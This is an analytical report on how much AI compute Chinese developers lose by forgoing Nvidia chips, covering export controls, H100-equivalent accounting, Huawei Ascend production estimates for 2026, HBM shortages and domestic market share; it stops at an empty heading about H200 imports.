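# The near-term compute cost to Chinese AI developers of forgoing Nvidia accelerators

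## How the compute lost by forgoing Nvidia chips is measured

Developers train and run AI models on accelerators, chips designed for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. The American company Nvidia held about 90% of the Chinese accelerator market before US export controls began in 2022. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) notes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, put the share at 50% in May 2025. The US and Chinese governments are now pushing Chinese developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek further away from Nvidia. The US restricts what Nvidia may sell or rent to them, and China steers them toward domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend line. With fewer Nvidia chips, developers have less compute, the arithmetic available for training models and serving users, unless something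 else makes up the difference. The loss is hard to measure because chips differ in several ways at once and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought.

### What limits an accelerator

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of text through the model on thousands of chips for weeks. A chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on many pieces of text before it needs the next one. Its arithmetic units therefore stay fairly busy, and their speed usually determines how fast training runs. Engineers measure that speed in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

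Inference, the running of a finished model, has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens prefill to training, in that arithmetic is often the limit. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every step the chip has to reread the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for the conversation so far, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle while data arrives from memory. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Reasoning models, which write long stretches of intermediate text before they answer, operate almost entirely in decode, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026).

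A simple formula, the roofline model, ties the two limits together. In the version that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives, it is:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its memory, and arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a job performs per byte read. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through a case on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to stay under US limits. A job must perform about 74 operations per byte to keep the H20's arithmetic units fully busy, but decoding for 64 requests at once performs only about 11 operations per byte. So when the job uses 80% of the memory bandwidth, which is a good result, it uses only 12% of the arithmetic capacity. This low figure is due to the job's arithmetic intensity and doesn't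 indicate a fault.

The links between chips also limit performance, because large models no longer fit on one chip. Training needs high bandwidth, while decode depends more on low latency because it sends small, frequent messages. Nvidia's NVLink carries up to 900 GB/s per chip, compared with 64 GB/s for the common PCIe 4.0 standard. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei's own link technology has less than half of NVLink's bandwidth.

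Poor software also lowers the share of a chip's peak rate that a job reaches, without changing the peak itself. CANN, the programming platform for Huawei's Ascend chips, appeared in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. Developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation in CANN, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their training code over. The time engineers spend on these problems isn't counted in any unit of compute.

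### H100-equivalents and where they mislead

The usual unit for adding up unlike chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a research group's public database, computes it like this:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"8-bit" means that each number is stored in 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because developers now widely use it for inference and, at the major labs, for training. B300-equivalents are calculated the same way, but with Nvidia's newer B300 as the unit. One B300 is about 2.3 H100e.

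The table compares four chips. The Nvidia arithmetic rates and the H200's bandwidth come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report that argues against the sales. The H20's bandwidth comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the remaining specifications come from Blablová and Rahman. The last column shows the result of the roofline formula for a decode job at 11 operations per byte.

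| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e per chip | Decode ceiling (TFLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.3 | 1.00 | 36 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 53 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 44 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 3.2 | about 0.76 | 35 |

Counting in H100-equivalents (H100e) treats the H100 and H200 as equal, although the H200 reads its memory over 40% faster. It understates the H20 even more. An H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic throughput, so a million of them count as only 150,000 H100e, but its maximum speed in decode, when a model generates its output, is about a fifth higher than an H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts in H100e throughout, acknowledges this problem with the H20.

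Published claims agree with the calculated 20% advantage. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put it at over 20% before the H20 reached mass production, so it probably derived the figure from the specifications. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* likewise reports 20% more peak tokens per second, and 25% less delay between tokens when the chip serves few requests at once. The advantage can disappear when the chip serves many requests. *SPAD* (2025) shows that decode shifts toward the arithmetic limit as the number of simultaneous requests grows, and the specifications above imply that the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 90 operations per byte. Long conversations counteract this shift because each request has its own cache, and reading those caches remains limited by memory bandwidth however many requests the chip handles. An H20 is therefore equivalent to between 0.15 and about 1.2 H100s, depending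 on the job.

H100e is also based on specifications, which Epoch AI itself calls an imperfect proxy. For example, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has a 16-bit peak of 752 TFLOP/s, 76% of the H100's 989, but DeepSeek's engineers found that it performed about 60% as well as an H100. Blablová and Rahman convert this to 593 TFLOP/s, which is 60% of the H100's peak. That would be nearly 80% of the Ascend's own peak, a higher share than the H100 reached in SemiAnalysis's tests, where it delivered 700 to 750 TFLOP/s. It seems more likely that DeepSeek compared what the two chips delivered, in which case the Ascend managed 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, under 60% of its peak.

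McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also takes the 60% as a sign that the chip performs below its specification, which he puts at 80% of Nvidia's. Using either figure for the specification, one H100e of Ascend compute was worth roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of one H100e from Nvidia. IFP's *The H20 Problem* applies the 60% specifically to inference, so the discount in training could well be different.

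### The accounting

Usable compute is the arithmetic that chips deliver on real work:

usable compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × share of time available

Utilisation here means the share of its peak that a chip reaches while a job is running. The last term accounts for chips that are broken, idle between jobs or still waiting for a data centre. Multiplying the two gives the utilisation of a whole fleet, which is lower than that of a well-run training job, so comparing one company's fleet figure with another's job figure would show a gap even if the two performed equally well. The same calculation works for decode, with memory bandwidth in place of the arithmetic rate.

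The loss from going without Nvidia chips is then:

net loss = Nvidia compute forgone − domestic compute that replaces it − compute obtained by other routes

A Huawei chip reduces this loss only if it would have gone unused had Nvidia chips been available. IFP argues that Chinese chipmakers fall so far short of demand that they would sell everything they make even with American competition, so American chips would add to China's total. If that is right, the reduction from Huawei chips is close to zero however many Ascends Huawei ships. IFP was arguing for a policy, but its reasoning holds as long as domestic chips sell out. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, surveys Chinese commentary that makes the opposing argument, that imports would take away the customers and deployment experience domestic chipmakers need to grow. That may be true, but it takes years for new customers to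 lead to new factories, so the effect over one to three years is probably small.

The same test applies to the third term. Smuggled chips, chips rented in foreign data centres and weaker Nvidia products that remain legal count only to the extent that a company turned to them because it lacked the better ones.

In a hypothetical example, a developer forgoes 10,000 Nvidia chips, buys 8,000 domestic chips and rents 2,000 Nvidia chips abroad.

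| Invented example | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e on paper | Utilisation | Time available | Usable H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia chips forgone | 10,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 40% | 90% | 3,600 |
| Domestic chips | 8,000 | 0.75 | 6,000 | 30% | 80% | 1,440 |
| Rented Nvidia chips | 2,000 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 40% | 90% | 720 |

The developer is short 2,000 of 10,000 H100e on paper, or 20%, but 1,440 of 3,600 in usable compute, or 40%. If it would have bought half of the domestic chips anyway, only the other half replaces Nvidia chips, and the usable loss rises to 2,160, or 60%, even though its hardware is the same.

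### The restrictions since 2022

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, using limits on arithmetic rate and link bandwidth. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links than the restricted chips but nearly the same arithmetic rate. A year later the United States restricted those too. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had a low arithmetic rate but high memory bandwidth. The rules at the time did not cap memory bandwidth. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, and in July Nvidia announced that licences would be granted. But that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied building, and by December, IFP reported, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the chip.

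On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In July 2026 a US commerce official said that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November some 600,000 were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation, called Hopper, to China (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Two days later a US rule took effect that extends licensing to chips in data centres anywhere that provide significant compute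 to Chinese-headquartered companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing limits (BIS, 2026).

### Whose loss, and compared with what

Responsibility for the missing compute varies with the chip and the month. US controls bar the sale of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, so Washington is responsible for their absence, whatever Beijing would have preferred. Beijing bears the larger share for the H200 in 2026, since Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But the record is mixed even there, because Wang and Delach describe the US State Department holding up licences in February for a security review, and Nvidia gave no reason for its halt in November.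 Responsibility is even harder to assign for the H20 in late 2025, which needed an American licence and faced a Chinese ban. When either barrier alone would block sales, removing one restores no compute, and any split of the loss between the two governments is arbitrary.

Each government's choices also influence the other's. Chinese commentators surveyed by Wang and Delach treat the sudden H20 cutoff of April 2025 as proof that Washington can withdraw access at will, so Beijing's caution is partly a product of US policy. McGuire, writing soon after the H200 decision, considered the Chinese refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to extract better chips. The H200 offer fitted that reading, but Beijing's refusal to let the H200 in at scale for most of the following year fits it much less well. US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM also limit Huawei's output,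 which increases the compute that Chinese developers lose when Beijing refuses Nvidia chips.

The estimated loss depends more on the counterfactual, the scenario used for comparison, than on any of the hardware corrections. McGuire models three million H200s going to China in 2026. In July, The Information reported, according to AsiaOne's summary, that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000, for training only. Taking the first figure as what China gave up makes the loss at least 15 times as large as taking the second, whereas the discount for Ascend chips falling short of their specifications is about a quarter.

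The natural baseline for measuring the compute lost through Beijing's choices is what Chinese developers would have had if they had bought the Nvidia chips available to them, up to the amount they could have afforded and installed. The additional compute they would have had if they could also buy Blackwells is lost because of US controls. The baseline shifts as the available chips change. If Nvidia's halt lasts, Beijing will have little left to refuse except the stock in Hong Kong and Nvidia's weaker export-compliant cards, and more of any new loss will be outside its control.

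## Huawei's Ascend output in 2026

Huawei produces more AI compute than any other Chinese chip designer, so its Ascend line is the largest domestic source of replacements for Nvidia chips. In a 2026 model of the company's production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei can't make more mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most of the HBM it has comes from a foreign stockpile that is about to run out.

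### From memory to 1.5 million chips

A finished accelerator package contains one or more logic dies that do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, and a silicon base with dense wiring that connects the two. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will run out of HBM first. It estimates how much HBM Huawei can get from each source, determines which Ascend model that memory fits, and calculates how many chips Huawei can complete.

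Half of the chips in Epoch AI's total are Ascend 950PRs, which it infers contain no HBM. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has 128 GB of memory but reads it at 1.6 TB/s, half the rate of the 910C. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type, partly because a purported image of the chip shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produced LPDDR in volume. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where low bandwidth matters least. The figure of 750,000 chips is a production target, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* also gives, so half of Epoch AI's total depends on Huawei's plans rather than on the memory calculation.

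The 910C uses foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, and that one chip in five fails during packaging. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used part of the stockpile on about 300,000 910Bs, an older chip with four stacks, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. The rest of the calculation is:

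stacks left = 10.4 million − (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 2.8 million

910Cs from these stacks = 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000

Epoch AI adds 150,000, for a total of 430,000, because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

The 950DT has the same logic dies as the 950PR but reads its memory at 4 TB/s, which suits it to decode and training. The stockpiled HBM stacks are too slow for it. CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC, can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 chips with 96 GB each, and Epoch AI expects smuggled HBM to add 80,000. Epoch AI derives its smuggling figures from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative. Without any smuggling in either year, the total would be 230,000 chips lower, or about 15%.

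The table below converts these chips to H100e. For the 910C, which doesn't natively support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit rates instead.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | LPDDR-type memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
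| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | about 870,000 |

The sum is within 2% of Epoch AI's figure of 880,000, and small differences in the specifications probably explain the gap. The average Nvidia chip in 2026 is worth about 3.9 H100e, because most are B300s or the newer Rubin. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

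Huawei does a little better on memory bandwidth. The same 1.5 million chips have about as much bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s, which Epoch AI's figures imply is 5% to 6% of Nvidia's total. Huawei probably does worse on delivered performance, because its software is less mature. If the whole mix fell as far below its specifications as the 910C seems to, Huawei's 880,000 H100e would perform like 650,000 to 700,000 H100e from Nvidia.

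### How other estimates compare

McGuire set out two scenarios in December 2025. In the median scenario, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s. The aggressive scenario doubles that. At the conversion rates above, the two scenarios equal roughly 630,000 and 1.27 million H100e, and Epoch AI's estimate falls between them. In the median case, McGuire puts Huawei's compute at under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 1% by 2027. For the aggressive case in 2026, McGuire gives 4% in one place and about 5% in another.

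McGuire's median case probably starts too low. It has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, and McGuire describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimates. But three months earlier, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimated 805,000 for 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but that looks like the report's forecast for 2026, which covers only the chips that Chinese-made memory could support.

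These disagreements hardly matter for the comparison with Nvidia, since Huawei's share is in single digits whichever estimate is right. They matter much more to Chinese developers, because McGuire's two scenarios differ by about 640,000 H100e, more than the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add.

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's target, however, so the match supports it less than an independent figure would. The schedule is also tight. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei planned full-scale 950PR shipments only for the second half of the year, and JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. The 950DT was due only in the fourth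 quarter. If Huawei made a third fewer 950PRs than planned, its output would fall by about 125,000 H100e, or 14%.

### Why memory runs out first

Patel and colleagues forecast the supply of logic dies and memory separately. They estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every available logic die, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with just the HBM that CXMT could make.

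Logic dies were plentiful because TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of export controls, and because SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was expanding. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process 60,000 wafers a month at its most advanced nodes in 2026, and calculated that a single-digit percentage of its capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies.

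HBM is harder to replace. Manufacturers have to thin ordinary memory dies, run vertical connections through them and bond eight or more in a stack. When Patel and colleagues wrote, CXMT hadn't yet installed the tools to convert its standard production lines, and US controls restrict some of those tools. Most of China's HBM came from Samsung, which sold it 11.4 million stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the US controls and their enforcement. In trade talks, the Chinese government asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC, which also suggests that HBM is the bottleneck.

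Patel and colleagues want stricter controls on Chinese memory makers, and a severe HBM shortage supports their case that the controls work. They forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM, close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but the agreement is partly luck because they counted 910Cs with eight stacks each and Epoch AI counted 950DTs with four. They also expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, and considered LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR, which Huawei shipped after they wrote, accounts for most of the difference between their forecast and Epoch AI's.

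Because the 950PR needs no HBM, something else must be limiting its output to 750,000. Tom's Hardware expects that number to fall short of demand and describes SMIC's capacity as the constraint, so the supply of logic dies may well be limiting this half of Huawei's output.

Huawei seems to have designed the 950 to save wafers. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply with area. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% for a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only 12% for an 800 mm² die. At the same defect rate, yield would be about 18% at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm². A wafer also has room for about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it produces over three times as many good ones. But each 950 is weaker, at 0.51 H100e instead of the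 910C's 0.76. McGuire sees this drop as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to produce advanced chips at scale, and perhaps that TSMC made nearly all the earlier ones. Epoch AI similarly cites reports that TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, and it expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC.

### When the stockpile runs out

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. Chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM make up 510,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips, and about 42% of the H100e because the 910C has the highest arithmetic rate of the three. Without them, Huawei would make 990,000 chips, worth about 500,000 H100e.

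The amount of this that Huawei can replace in 2027 depends mostly on CXMT. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and will reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate of the 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

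If CXMT expands steadily between those dates, chips made in 2027 will use three to four times as many HBM wafers as those made in 2026. By this rough calculation, Huawei could make around 800,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs in 2027. It made 750,000 chips with HBM of any origin in 2026, so the growth in Chinese HBM would do little more than replace the supply from the stockpile. Better yields would raise the 2027 figure, and a switch to the 144 GB version of the chip would lower it. Any large increase in 2027 would have to come from more 950PRs, more smuggling or a faster expansion at CXMT.

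Huawei also has to share CXMT's output with Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and Cambricon, which are all expanding production of their own chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Ordinary memory is scarce as well. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times its level a year earlier. CXMT's chief executive credited higher production and better prices during a shortage that began in 2025. High prices give CXMT a reason to keep using wafers for ordinary memory, and Huawei has to buy the LPDDR for its 950PRs in the same tight market.

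Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would be about 1% of Nvidia's output. It attributes the gap to how much usable HBM each company has and how much performance each gets per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
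| Arithmetic per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total arithmetic | almost 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Each total is the product of the two applicable factors above it, allowing for rounding. In 2026 the HBM shortage accounts for nearly all of the gap, and Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's. By 2028 CXMT and XMC will have expanded and improved their yields, but Nvidia will have moved to much stronger chips, so the two factors will contribute about equally to the gap in arithmetic.

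The 9× figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip of 2028, will have 256 GB of memory, while earlier reports put it at 1 TB and recent ones as low as 192 GB. Nvidia is considering less memory per chip because it faces an HBM shortage of its own. If Rubin Ultra had 1 TB, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be 2× to 3×, and Nvidia could make far fewer chips from the same supply. Even so, Epoch AI's confidence intervals leave a gap of more than 20×.

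Smuggling wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia either. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks smuggling on that scale is implausible, but the case shows how much more Huawei could produce if memory weren't scarce, provided SMIC could supply the logic dies.

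The chips themselves will improve slowly. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, from the 950 to the 960 at the end of 2027 and the 970 at the end of 2028. Smaller transistors can't provide most of that gain, because US and allied controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines and its next process fits only about 20% more transistors in the same area. Huawei will have to use larger dies or put more of them in each package, which will cause more defects and make failures more expensive. If it succeeds, the 970 will come close to the peak rate of Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024.

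### The 950DT compared with the H100 and B300

The 950DT is the Ascend chip most comparable to Nvidia's data-centre chips. In the table below, the decode ceiling is the roofline limit at 11 operations per byte, as in the earlier comparison of Nvidia's chips with the 910C. The B300's 8-bit rate is calculated from its rating of about 2.3 H100e.

| | Nvidia H100 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
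| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,000 | about 4,500 |
| 4-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | not supported | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Decode ceiling (TFLOP/s) | 36 | 44 | 88 |
| Price | – | $20,000 (assumed) | about $40,000 |

The 950DT has half the arithmetic rate of the H100, which first shipped in 2022, but about a fifth more memory bandwidth. On paper, it would be slower than the H100 for training and prefill and slightly faster for decode. The B300 has twice the 950DT's bandwidth, 4.5 times its 8-bit rate and 6.75 times its 4-bit rate. According to McGuire, no Ascend chip will beat the H200 on either arithmetic or bandwidth until the 960.

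The cheaper 950PR has half the H100's 8-bit rate and half its bandwidth, yet Tom's Hardware places it between the H100 and the H200. That ranking may come from comparing the chips at different precisions, since the 950PR's 4-bit rate of 2,000 TFLOP/s is almost the same as the H100's 8-bit rate.

By Epoch AI's figures, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT and a little over twice as much 8-bit arithmetic, while the two chips provide equal bandwidth per dollar. These ratios assume that the 950DT costs $20,000, a price for which Epoch AI had no authoritative source and which looks high given Huawei's expected revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, which is $8,000 per chip if it makes 1.5 million. That average includes the 950PR, which should be much cheaper, and revenue can lag production,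 so the 950DT could still cost well over $8,000. At about $9,000, it would match the B300's 8-bit arithmetic per dollar and provide more than twice the bandwidth per dollar.

Better-value Ascend chips would save Chinese developers money but wouldn't get them more chips, because Huawei already sells all the Ascends it can make and its customers in China can't legally buy Nvidia's B300s.

### Linking weaker chips into larger systems

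Huawei compensates for weak chips in part by connecting more of them. In Nvidia's NVL72, the 72 chips in a rack can each send data at 0.9 TB/s at the same time, but traffic that leaves the rack drops to 0.1 TB/s per chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links between racks to connect 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks at 0.4 TB/s per chip.

On paper, the Huawei system has more compute, at about 290 H100e versus 165 for 72 B300s. Tom's Hardware reports that the system draws nearly four times as much power as the previous model of Nvidia's comparable system, so it needs roughly twice the electricity per H100e. McGuire lists electricity generation as an area where China matches or surpasses the United States, which suggests that the extra power raises costs without limiting how many systems China can run.

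Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, was due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and connects 8,192 chips. That is too many for every pair to have a full-speed connection, so Huawei links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip counting both directions, or 1 TB/s each way. A chip can send data into the shared network at that rate, but data may move much more slowly between two distant chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of the speed between distant chips, so outsiders can't yet judge how the system performs on large jobs.

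This arrangement especially suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. When a developer spreads the experts over more chips, each chip stores and reads fewer of them, which partly offsets its weakness. The messages this adds between chips are tiny, so Huawei's lower-bandwidth links matter less. Software has to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, or the shared parts of the network become congested. A larger system also has more switches and optical parts, which take up space and power and fail more often. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip racks, and a SuperPoD has over 100 times as many chips.

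Linking chips lets one developer run a bigger job, but it doesn't increase the total compute in China. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill 39 SuperPoDs, each with about as many H100e as 25 Nvidia B300 racks. Even under McGuire's aggressive assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 rack-scale systems. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that networked systems make Huawei more dependent on producing chips in volume. It also reports that Chinese memory makers are looking into replacing HBM with large quantities of DDR5, which is ordinary server memory.

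### A 90% market share in a shortage

Market-share figures are much more favourable to Chinese chips. In August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. In December 2025, TrendForce had expected about half. Nikkei Asia's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* reports a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein of about 80% for Chinese makers and 8% for Nvidia. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), published in July, gives a lower figure. The forecasts probably differ partly because they define the market differently.

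None of them measures whether buyers get enough chips. A domestic share is the number of Chinese chips sold divided by all chips sold, so it rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Chinese makers sell no more. It doesn't count chips that buyers wanted but couldn't get. TrendForce's forecast is therefore compatible with its *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026), which found in June that the imbalance between demand and supply was widening, with advanced logic, HBM and packaging all severely constrained.

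Shipment data for the first half of 2026 suggest that domestic chips gained share in China while the overall market shrank. *AI芯片行业* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中金在线, cites the research firm IDC's count of 991,000 GPU accelerators shipped in China, about 26%, or some 350,000 chips, fewer than a year earlier. The article's headline puts the domestic share at over 60%. But IDC's count covers GPUs, and Huawei classes its Ascends as a different kind of processor. If the count leaves them out, the whole market may have shrunk less or even grown.

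Chinese companies' purchases of weaker Nvidia products are another sign of shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relays a Financial Times report that they bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards because they were short of computing power. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of a newer workstation card and that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need, so the shortfall is probably smaller than these orders imply.

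The most direct comparison of supply and demand comes from China Money Network, a financial data service, which in October 2026 reported a projected domestic supply of 3.5 million AI chips for the year, about 1 million of them made abroad, against demand of over 5 million. At those numbers, domestic supply would meet at most 70% of demand. The figures probably come from the Financial Times report on gaming and workstation cards, which Tom's Hardware covered on the same day. In both accounts, domestic production at least doubles in 2026 but still falls short of what the large technology companies need. China Money Network's version is a second-hand summary with at least one clear error, since it puts demand in 2023 at over 10 million chips, higher than its figure for 2026.

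If Huawei makes 1.5 million of the 3.5 million, other Chinese designers make about 2 million. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, and Tom's Hardware, in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, both expect Huawei and Cambricon to lead the market. Li also names Hygon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, and TrendForce covers Baidu's Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX.

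These companies probably can't make 2 million chips as powerful as Huawei's. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the CXMT HBM left after Huawei takes its share is enough for only about 70,000 chips with as much memory as the smaller 950DT. The companies may have some foreign HBM left, and chips made abroad may get their memory there, but many of the 2 million probably have slower memory or much less of it.

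Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute to Huawei. If that is right, Chinese makers will produce a total of about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, and the 2 million chips from designers other than Huawei will average only 0.11 H100e each, less than an H20. If those chips were as powerful as the average Ascend, the total would be about 2 million H100e. The lower total fits the HBM shortage better, but Epoch AI's 80% estimate may be out of date because the other makers are growing quickly.

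More spending on Chinese chips will do little to raise this total in the short term. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reported on 2 December that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers. Prices for the 950PR had risen by about 20% earlier in the year, when DeepSeek released a model optimised for Ascend chips and orders surged. As long as memory and logic dies remain scarce, a large new buyer will mostly raise prices further and take chips that other Chinese companies would have bought.

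## The H200 chips China did not import in 2026

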